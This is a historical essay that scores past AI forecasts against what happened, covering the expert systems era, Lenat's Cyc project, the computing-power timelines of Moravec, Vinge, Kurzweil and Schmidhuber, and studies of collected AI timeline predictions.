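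The continued use of rule-based programs is good evidence for the third explanation. NASA began writing CLIPS, a tool for building such programs without Lisp, in 1985, and people still use it. Banks and insurers run rule engines to approve loans and check claims, usually under the name "business rules". In 2008 IBM agreed to pay about $340 million for ILOG, a French company that sold this kind of software. The forecast that companies would find rule-based programs useful came true, but investors who expected a separate industry with its own computers were wrong.

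### The warnings of 1984

In 1982 Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and then great disappointment, "as happened before". Two years later, on a conference panel, Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote XCON) described an AI winter as a worst case that he did not expect. The transcript that he and colleagues published contains several other forecasts, some better than his.

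| Speaker | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ron Ohlander, DARPA | A shakeout soon among makers of machines and expert systems | Came true from 1987 |
| Ron Ohlander, DARPA | Government funding will hold up and probably grow | Wrong for expert systems, which DARPA cut from 1987 |
| Roger Schank, Yale | Large companies' AI groups will disappoint, and their presidents will complain to the Defense Department | Many companies lost interest; whether complaints caused DARPA's cuts is unclear |
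| B. Chandrasekaran, Ohio State | Perhaps an "AI dusk", with a smaller bubble that doesn't burst | Too mild for Lisp machines, fair for research |
| John McDermott, Carnegie Mellon | A much longer list of working systems in a few years | Came true by 1988 |
| John McDermott, Carnegie Mellon | Disappointed customers will become better informed, and will not turn away | Partly true, since many kept the rules and dropped the name |

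There were few working systems in 1984. When an audience member asked for successes other than R1 and added "I don't see any", John McDermott named a few but said he didn't know how much money they saved. A satisfied customer from a large company said his group was already replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI", even though the boom was at its height. Drew McDermott's worst case had included this kind of renaming.

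Schank also reviewed his own forecast at the meeting. In 1974 he had told a colleague, Eugene Charniak, that he could do the things he was promising within ten years. "I haven't done them", he said, and he now thought fifty years might not be enough. His research was mostly about programs that understand stories. If the language models of 2023 count as such programs, his 1974 forecast has a lateness ratio of 4.9 (49 years instead of ten), and his revised view was too pessimistic by about a decade.

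Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that when she was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1993–95, members were still worried about an AI winter and the main task was to agree on what AI was for.

### Whether the boom was about human-level machines

Muehlhauser concludes that people in the early 1980s were mostly excited about narrow commercial systems. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three predictions of human-level machine intelligence published between 1971 and 1992, and none depended on expert systems. He found one article that hinted at more than narrow systems, published in Fortune in 1982. It opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of "genuine intelligence", but the rest was about how hard it was to get simple programs to work.

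This is convincing about what experts put in print, but what the buyers had in mind is less certain. Schank told the panel about a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer thought such a system held everything a person knew and was "just like a person". When Schank objected that nobody could do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were. John McDermott, however, found that people with grand ideas about computers became quite modest once he asked what a program could do for them at work, and the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop had noticed the same thing. So there was probably some vague talk of human-like machines, but little of it was definite enough to be a forecast, and a company that bought a system to configure orders wasn't relying on it.

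Cyc was an exception. It belonged to the same approach, with rules that people wrote down, but its subject was everything.

### Why Lenat wanted to enter common sense by hand

Douglas Lenat, who wrote AM and Eurisko, ran Cyc at MCC for ten years and then moved it to his own company, Cycorp. He thought that expert systems failed outside their subjects because they lacked knowledge that any user took for granted. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper from the project, gives the example of a program with many rules about skin diseases. Nothing in the program rules out diseases in inanimate objects, so it might well diagnose a skin disease if a user described the spots on a rusty car.

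Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argued that a program needs a good deal of such knowledge before it can acquire more by reading or by learning from data. They wrote that people seldom learn anything from scratch, and instead find something familiar that is similar and remember the differences. A program with a large store of knowledge could learn quickly this way, but one that starts with almost none has nothing to compare a new fact with.

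Ten years later Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, illustrated the problem with Bar-Hillel's box and pen, and with the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Replacing "feared" with "advocated" changes the meaning of "they" from the police to the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions, but that anyone who knew a few things about police and demonstrators could easily do so. He saw no alternative to writing the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed, and says he thought at the outset that he had little chance of success.

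He most wanted the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out. His group took articles from a desk encyclopedia and wrote down whatever the author had assumed. For a short article on coke, the fuel, they wrote down that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, that burning uses fuel up, and that nobody runs an industrial process unless its products are worth more than its ingredients. The sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" took more work. The reader has to realise that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news, which follows from facts about fame, rivalry and why people pass on gossip.

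### What an assertion looks like

In English, Cyc's assertions sound almost insultingly obvious. Lenat lists "You have to be awake to eat" and "You cannot remember events that have not happened yet." In Cyc they are formulas in a logical language. Two simple ones, with an invented surgeon, look roughly like this:

```
(genls Surgeon Doctor)
(isa Okada Surgeon)
```

The first line means that all surgeons are doctors, and the second means that Okada is a surgeon. From these, the inference program can conclude that Okada is a doctor. If another assertion says that all doctors are people, the program can also conclude that Okada is a person and that whatever is usually true of people is true of Okada.

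Much of the difficulty came from rules that are usually true but have exceptions. For example, people can normally see each other's noses but not their hearts, yet a heart is visible during heart surgery, and neither is visible in the dark. Cyc therefore stores assertions with the contexts in which they hold and treats them as true by default. At first, each assertion also had a numerical certainty, similar to those in MYCIN. This became unmanageable once dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, because they began adjusting digits far past the decimal point to make one rule override another. Lenat's group replaced most of the numbers with statements that one assertion is more likely than another, and had the program compare the arguments for and against a conclusion.

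### The forecasts for Cyc

Lenat and colleagues planned to build Cyc in roughly a decade. They estimated that entering a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day. They expected each article to need dozens of new common-sense entries at first, but only one new entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand. If all went well, Cyc would become the basis for "knowledge utilities akin to electric utilities".

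| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1985: about 150 person-years to enter a desk encyclopedia | About 100 person-years spent by 1995, and about 2,000 in all, on a somewhat different task |
| 1986: 250,000 rules to complete Cyc | About a million by 1995 and 30 million in the end, without completing it |
| 1990: a knowledge base of the order of 100 million axioms | About 30 per cent of that |
| By the mid-1990s, Cyc gathers more knowledge by reading and learning | Not achieved on any large scale by the end of 2026; lateness ratio more than 3.8, counting from 1984 |

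The 1990 target comes from *Cyc* by Lenat, Guha and colleagues (1990). The final totals come from Liu's *Cyc*, which puts the cost at $200 million, or just under $7 an assertion. The IT History Society reports a 1986 estimate of 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work, but other accounts give at least 1,000 person-years. Even the larger estimate was only half the effort the project took.

Lenat reasonably objected to scoring Cyc by its number of assertions, because a smaller number could mean a better system. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and one general rule, that occupations are independent unless one is a type of the other, replaced about a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". The forecast about learning is therefore the one that matters, since the hand-written part was only meant to get Cyc started. Lenat wrote in 1995 that Cyc was approaching the point where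 reading and machine learning could take over, and that his hopes for the next ten years were very high.

They had not taken over by 2016, when MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described attempts to sell Cyc to hospitals and banks. For each customer, staff still interviewed specialists and read documents to add knowledge to the system. In one search for insider dealing, Cyc flagged two people because an organisational chart showed that they had once sat next to each other, and it applied the rule that people who sit together know each other. This was a use of common sense, but a programmer who thought of the rule could have added it to an ordinary expert system.

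Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that used Cyc. Cycorp survived for decades, unlike most AI firms of the 1980s. But Cyc's publicly known applications, such as combining databases and answering questions from them, closely resemble products that other companies sell without a knowledge base of thirty million assertions. Cycorp was secretive and stayed away from the public tests researchers use to compare systems, so nobody can say how much general ability Cyc had, and Liu finds no evidence that it had any.

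The writer and software maker Stephen Wolfram is kinder. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he calls Cyc a magnificent experiment that showed the need to go beyond logic alone. He has spent decades building a rival way of putting knowledge into computers, so he was perhaps unlikely to conclude otherwise, but Cyc's record does little to contradict him.

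### Common sense from text

Language models learned most of what Lenat's group had tried to write down by reading text. By 2019, neural networks had mostly solved the Winograd puzzles, including the one about the police and the demonstrators. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande, a much larger and harder set on which people score about 94. Lenat had also looked forward to a word processor that would catch "sock" typed for "dock" in a sentence about Huck resting his toes on a warm wooden dock, even though "sock" and "toes" often occur together. Current models routinely correct such errors.

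If 2019 is the year when machines learned common sense by reading, Lenat's forecast has a lateness ratio of 3.2, but his method contributed almost nothing to the result. The networks began with random connection strengths, so a learner did not need a large store of hand-written facts first. Lenat had also thought that the most basic facts would hardly ever appear in print, and few writers do bother to say that people eat while awake. But his group could work out what the coke article's writer had assumed from traces in the wording, and a network trained on billions of sentences can evidently pick up many of the same traces.

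Lenat was right, more generally, that broad everyday knowledge would make programs less brittle, and he expected this when most of the industry was selling narrow programs. He also acknowledged the risk to his own project. In 1995 he asked whether users might get far enough with something simpler than Cyc, and answered that nobody knew and that experience would settle it.

Defenders of Cyc think experience has settled only part of the question. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) argued that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, needs a great deal of data and can't explain its results. Lenat's last published assessment, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), appeared a few weeks before he died. He wrote it with the psychologist Gary Marcus, who says in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that he has argued throughout his career for joining neural networks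 to symbolic AI. They grant that language models have uncanny abilities, but object that the models' plausible answers aren't guaranteed to be correct. Cyc can list every step of an argument and where each fact came from. They propose combining the two, with language models suggesting new knowledge for Cyc and Cyc checking what the models produce.

Cycorp's complaint about explanation is partly out of date, because models now readily give reasons for their answers, though those reasons may not match how the answers were produced. Its point about guarantees still holds. Some of the mathematics of 2026 used a similar combination, in which a trained network found the proof and Lean checked it. This supports combining the two approaches more than it supports Cyc itself. A theorem has an exact formal statement that a checker can test, while a rule such as "you can usually see people's noses" holds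 only by default, and a chain of many such rules can lead to a wrong conclusion even when every step is visible.

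## Forecasts from computing power: Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Lenat estimated how long Cyc would take from the rate at which people could enter facts. Hans Moravec thought the date of human-level machine intelligence depended mainly on the price of computing, which is easier to measure. He first estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work. He then plotted how many operations per second a fixed sum of money had bought in past years, extended the line, and read off the year in which it reached his estimate for the brain.

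Because growth is exponential, a forecaster who underestimates the brain's computing power tenfold will be only about five years early if computing per dollar doubles every 18 months. Errors about the growth rate matter more. A thousandfold gap closes in 10 years if computing per dollar doubles every year, but takes 25 years if it doubles every two and a half years.

### From the retina to the whole brain

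Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did similar work:

1. A million fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.
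3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all of it does as much work for its size, matching it takes 100 trillion instructions a second.

Scaling up by volume is the doubtful part. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled by neuron count and arrived at 10 trillion. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. Scaling by the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would have given only 1 trillion.

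Moravec found some support in chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of an ordinary computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 20,000 trillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second for each connection. Some people at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than this, and that the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would take 50 years.

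### Moravec's dates and the machines that arrived

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his forecast dates had changed. In 1974 he estimated the brain's power at about a trillion operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of Intel's new chips in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer of that power in about 20 years, if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did.

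*Mind Children* forecast that the computing power needed to match the human brain, which it put at 10 trillion operations a second, would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. A decade after the book, Moravec raised the requirement to 100 trillion but still expected cheap machines to reach it before 2030, because prices had fallen faster than he had assumed. In 2004 he recalled the book's personal computer forecast as a $10,000 computer by "about 2020 or 2030".

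Graphics cards are probably the fairest comparison for cheap machines, since they do most of the arithmetic in AI programs. Ordinary processors are much slower. Foresight Institute's *HEPP Human Equivalent Processing Power* put a top-end personal computer from just before 2010 at around 0.1 trillion operations a second.

| Year | Machine | Price when new | Trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
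| 2004 | Cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech | About $6 million | 10 |
| 2010 | Nvidia GTX 480 graphics card | $499 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | Nvidia RTX 3080 graphics card | $699 | 30 |
| 2025 | Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | $1,999 | 105 |

The supercomputer forecast came true six years early, with a lateness ratio of 0.7. By 2026 anyone could buy a card that did 100 trillion operations a second. The card alone uses up Moravec's budget of $1,000 in 1998 money, or about $1,950 in 2025 money. But his date was "before 2030", so this is close enough to count his forecast for a $1,000 computer as met, with a ratio of 0.8.

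Moravec was right even though the trend slowed. He had reported a doubling of operations per dollar every year in the late 1990s, but between the cards of 2010 and 2020 the figure rose about sixteenfold, a doubling every two and a half years. If he had extended the earlier pace, he would have named 2016, but he chose a later date, which left room for a slowdown.

The RTX 5090 falls far short of Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 terabytes. The card has 32 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of that. Either cheap machines still have far less memory than the brain, or a byte per connection was too high an estimate.

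Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He did not expect intelligence to arrive as soon as the hardware did. He compared progress to a flood that had covered arithmetic, was reaching chess and theorem proving, and would cover movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction within another half century. Machines became capable of conversation well before housework, which is not quite the order he described.

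### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, used the trend in computer hardware to predict when machines would become more intelligent than people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year forecast for three decades, so he also gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because he thought nobody could use past experience to predict what would happen once such machines were designing better ones.

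Vinge expected writing the program to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so he thought the machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If his forecast failed, he expected hardware to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. Single processors did stop getting much faster in that decade, but the total computing that people could buy continued to grow.

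### Kurzweil's 2009 list and its two scores

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) makes many predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He based them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the price and capacity of information technology improve exponentially regardless of wars, recessions or the fate of any particular kind of chip. For 2009 he predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, that telephones would commonly translate speech, and that cars would use intelligent roads for long journeys.

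In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", a total of 86 per cent. Stuart Armstrong got very different results when he split the same part of the book into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer took the statements in a different random order and rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) gives the results for his nine volunteers and for a separate group recruited through a website called Youtopia. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019.

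| Who scored it | List | True or nearly | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains only 8 of the 44 percentage points between his assessment and that of Armstrong's group. He rated predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true a year or so late, because he had made them by decade.

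Most of the gap probably comes from how loosely he reads his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets, citing a travel jacket with 18 pockets as evidence. To reach a dozen computers on and around the body, he counted the printer on the desk and suggested counting each processor core separately. A volunteer who knew only the book's wording would probably not have interpreted it this way.

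The score also depends on how scorers divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a failed idea scored 50 per cent. Kurzweil himself had earlier counted 108 predictions for 2009 instead of 147, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Some volunteers may also have marked predictions wrongly because they had not heard of products already on sale.

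The volunteers' score is the better guide to what a reader in 1999 would have expected. We can't tell from it how hard the predictions were, because nobody asked other people in 1999 to make the same ones. Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was far better than chance for statements this specific. He and his colleagues later judged the forecasts surprisingly good and Kurzweil's self-assessment very inaccurate.

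### The 2019 list

The 2019 list did worse. Half of all the volunteers' answers were "false". They agreed unanimously on only five statements, which they all rated false. All five were about virtual reality or three-dimensional calls; one was that anyone could use a convincing artificial sense of touch. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

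Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 money, about $6,000 in 2019, would match his estimate of the brain's computing power, 20,000 trillion operations a second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) found that an Apple machine costing over $10,000 performed 11 trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of that. Graphics cards would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. At the end of 2026 the same money still doesn't buy the computing power he forecast, so the lateness ratio is more than 1.3.

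He did better on some of the software. According to a comment on Armstrong's results, captioning glasses, good speech recognition and everyday translation apps became real only shortly before 2020, and few people in 1999 would have believed his forecast that neural networks would be in wide use. In the list printed by Computer Graphics World (2000), he also predicted widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test in trials that knowledgeable observers would reject. That describes the Eugene Goostman affair of 2014 very well.

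### Schmidhuber's outlook for 2031

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German neural network researcher, made a similar forecast at a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary. Schmidhuber (2006), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, started from the common estimate that the best supercomputers had about 1 per cent of the brain's raw power. If computers became a thousand times faster every decade, they would be at least a million times faster by 2031, so a supercomputer would have 10,000 "brain powers". He called this a trivial prediction. He also expected fairly general problem-solving programs to beat most or all people in many commercially interesting fields.

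The supposedly trivial part is in more doubt. The fastest supercomputer of 2006 did about 280 trillion operations a second. El Capitan, the fastest on the standard list in late 2025, did 1.8 million trillion, about 6,400 times as many, which is 64 brain powers by Schmidhuber's yardstick. AI companies' clusters do much better at the less precise arithmetic that neural networks need. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a size one company reached in 2024, comes to more than 3,000 brain powers, though it cost billions of dollars. The forecast about problem-solving programs has arguably come true already, at least in programming and mathematics.

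He also listed great events in history, from the first migrations out of Africa to the World Wide Web, at intervals that kept halving, and found that they converged around 2040. He then largely withdrew the claim, writing that he was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the result, and that perhaps people just remember recent centuries in more detail, so that history always seems to be speeding up.

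### Hardware without a program

Critics of this method have objected from the start that a computer fast enough to run a mind is no use without a program for one. The objection is correct about any single machine. A $30 million IBM supercomputer passed Moravec's 100 trillion before 2010, and nobody could get it to hold a conversation. The forecasters mostly accepted this. Vinge said so, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that Kurzweil agreed software would also need substantial progress. John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's doctorate, took the opposite view from Moravec and held that the computers of the 1970s were already good enough and only ideas were missing.

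Moravec argued that thirty years of slow progress in AI was weak evidence about what faster computers could do, because AI researchers had not been using them. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but researchers kept moving to cheaper machines as their budgets shrank, and had about a million instructions per second throughout. Chess programs, which ran on the biggest machines available, improved steadily.

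He also argued that faster computers change how people write programs. When computers ran at 10 million instructions a second, programs that read print relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. Above 100 million, the programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He expected big computers "at the factory" to train programs on large collections of examples, and manufacturers to then copy the trained programs into millions of smaller machines. This is a good description of how companies now make and sell language models.

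Events since 2012 mostly support Moravec. The network that won the ImageNet contest that year learned by backpropagation, which was well known by 1986, and trained for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Its training took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. At the million operations a second available to Moravec's colleagues in 1986, it would have taken about 15,000 years, and no improvement to the program would have made the experiment possible.

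Neural networks then kept improving fairly regularly as they grew larger and were trained with more data and computation. Researchers describe this improvement with formulas called scaling laws. In one that OpenAI researchers fitted in 2020, a tenfold increase in computation cut a language model's prediction error by about 11 per cent. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count these laws and the trend in computing among the few inputs with real predictive value in current forecasts.

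But McCarthy was partly right. A new network design in 2017 made large language models practical, and later improvements reduced the computation needed for a given result, halving it about every eight months by one estimate. Researchers still had to find these ideas, although hardware made it possible to find them by experiment.

Moravec's figures fit the outcome surprisingly well. A brain running at his estimate of 100 trillion operations a second performs about 10^23 operations in its first thirty years, and training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23. Llama 3.1, one of the models that passed Turing's test in 2025, needs about 8 trillion operations a second to write ten words a second, which is close to the figure in *Mind Children*. The match may be partly coincidence, since Llama does much less than a brain.

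His economic argument held up less well. He thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to produce one artificial person when there were "millions of inexpensive original-model humans", so AI would have to wait for cheap computers. Companies have spent far more than that on training a single model, because they can sell copies of it to many customers. Moravec described such copying in the same paper but didn't account for it when he predicted the date.

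### Settled and open in December 2026

| Forecast | Status | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10 trillion operations a second in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Met in 2004 | 0.7 |
| Moravec, 1998: 100 trillion in a cheap machine before 2030 | Met for speed in 2025, not for memory | 0.8 |
| Moravec: robots start to rival human intelligence by 2050 | Open | |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open | |
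| Kurzweil, 1999: a $4,000 computer matches the brain in 2019 | Missed | More than 1.3 |
| Kurzweil, 1999: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Met in 2025 for short tests, open for long ones | 0.9 for short tests |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the singularity in the mid-2040s | Open | |
| Schmidhuber, 2006: 10,000 brain powers in a supercomputer by 2031 | Open | |
| Schmidhuber, 2006: general problem-solvers that beat most people in many commercial fields by 2031 | Arguably met | Below 0.8 |

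Vinge's forecast has four years left, although his looser deadline, "within thirty years", passed in 2023. Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a repost of a comment in Nature, answers yes, but Vinge's forecast requires machines that clearly surpass people, and the best agents still fall short of a professional on most freelance projects.

In 2002, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on Kurzweil's date for the Turing test, with the money to go to a charity of the winner's choice. Their rules require three judges to question each contestant for two hours, so the five-minute and fifteen-minute tests of 2025 don't settle the bet. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a continuing dispute about whether language models have passed the Turing test. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that if a computer passed in 2033, he would lose the bet but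 his forecast would still be "essentially correct".

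## What the collected timeline predictions show

Kurzweil and Moravec published the reasoning behind their dates, so a scorer can check it step by step. Many other people have predicted the year human-level machine intelligence would arrive, with little explanation. We can't learn much from one such prediction, but a large collection might reveal habits that forecasters share. People have long suspected that forecasters always expect it in about twenty years or near the end of their own lives.

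Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested both suspicions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a collection of 257 predictions made about AI since 1950, of which 95 were timeline predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the collection from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### From statements to dates

The 95 predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, which he called its "median" estimate. If a forecaster gave a year with even odds, he used that year. He used the midpoint of a range and the middle respondent's answer in a survey. For forecasts of only partial intelligence, or of intelligence far beyond ours, he used the date without adjusting it.

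Armstrong had to guess what some predictions meant. "Within thirty years" could mean a deadline thirty years off or a range from now until then, with a midpoint only fifteen years away. The research project AI Impacts, which later re-examined the collection, gives a similar example in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Armstrong's method might place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the people who said them probably meant much the same thing.

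Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions by experts and 33 by non-experts. AI was predicted to be 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of the others (39 per cent). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their timescales were similar to the rest. Experts' predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of predicting the date better than non-experts, and that recent forecasts could well suffer from the same biases as the failed ones.

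### The spreadsheet error

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she traced the mistake to a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached the date. Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority" in that column, which apparently meant that they relied on an expert's unexplained judgement, whether the forecaster's own or somebody else's.

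A journalist who repeated a scientist's opinion could therefore count as an expert, while a scientist who gave reasons did not. The expert group included Brad Darrach, who wrote the Life article about Shakey, but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed that he had coded the data in one way and that its meaning was then misunderstood. He added that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

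Armstrong then made a new count using AI Impacts' division of the forecasters by field, which separates researchers who work directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for a machine with human breadth, from other AI researchers. The group sizes below are inferred from his percentages.

| Group | Predictions | Horizon of 10–25 years | Horizon over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 54% | 8% |
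| Other AI researchers | 22 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 15 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 8 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 58 | 36% | 22% |

The groups are tiny, and the 13 per cent in the fourth row represents one person. The figures suggest that AGI researchers expected success much sooner than other AI researchers did. This is unsurprising, because someone who thinks a general machine is close has more reason to spend a career on it. The table removes the evidence that experts and amateurs predict alike, but it doesn't show which group's dates are more accurate.

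### The Maes–Garreau law

The Maes–Garreau law is the claim that people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive around the end of their own lives. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to his post *The Maes-Garreau Point* on The Technium, Maes looked at people who had publicly predicted that they would be able to copy their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk, she compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched for every person.

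Maes didn't keep her data, so nobody can check this. Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity himself and found that half of the forecasters expected it before they died, assuming they lived to 100. That is weak support, since few people live that long and Kelly said "most", not half, when he stated the law.

The MIRI collection gives almost no support to the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts instead compared forecasters' ages with how far ahead they predicted AI. If the law held, a sixty-year-old would expect to wait about thirty years less for AI than a thirty-year-old, and the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, practically zero.

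AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still hold for predictions about copying minds, because copying might save the forecaster's life, which human-level machine intelligence alone would not do. Schmidhuber admitted a personal interest in his predicted date, so the motive exists, but it doesn't seem to have determined what most people predicted.

### The cleaned collection

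AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, entries that weren't about general intelligence, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed, bringing the total to 65.

The forecast horizon changed little over time. Its correlation with the year of the forecast was 0.13, and forecasts from before and after 2000 had similar horizons. However, most of the forecasters wrote within twenty years of one another, so this is weak evidence about how horizons change over longer periods.

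All six predictions from before 1980 had horizons below thirty years, the median for the whole set. If early forecasters had been like later ones, each prediction would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been 1.6 per cent. Dates like Good's and Minsky's were therefore unusually early even for predictions about AI.

AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people. In about half of the comparisons, the surveys gave dates around a decade later, and in the others the dates were roughly the same. For example, the median date was 2051 among AI researchers who made public statements and 2062 among those questioned by one interviewer. Someone with a surprising opinion is more likely to publish it, so the published record probably makes the field look more excited than it was.

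Muehlhauser found that the collection is also narrow, with 71 per cent of its 65 predictions coming from three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who had met mostly on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012.

Kruel's interviewees were varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, but Kruel asked them all much the same questions within a short time. Most of the interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the circle of futurists. Wang and Potter may just have collected the forecasts that were easiest to find. Muehlhauser came across several more in his reading, and he suspects that a search among machine-learning researchers might have produced a fairly different set.

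### The poll of 1972

Donald Michie, one of Lighthill's opponents, reported a poll in 1973 that is a better guide to what early researchers thought. In it, British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence predicted when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* gives the number of participants as 67.

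No machine of that kind existed when the fifty years ended in 2022, so the most pessimistic group, which was also the largest, was right. The answer "20 years" has a lateness ratio of at least 2.7. Armstrong's method counted all of these people's answers as a single prediction, and the original collection included the poll twice.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the poll's median answer, fifty years, was longer than in almost all later surveys, where thirty or forty years was usual. Researchers apparently did not just say "twenty years" every year. The poll seems to have offered only five answers, though, so someone who expected the machine in 35 years may have chosen fifty.

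*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the results as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 per cent for 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. These figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. The share expecting more than 50 years would then be 40 per cent, which makes no important difference.

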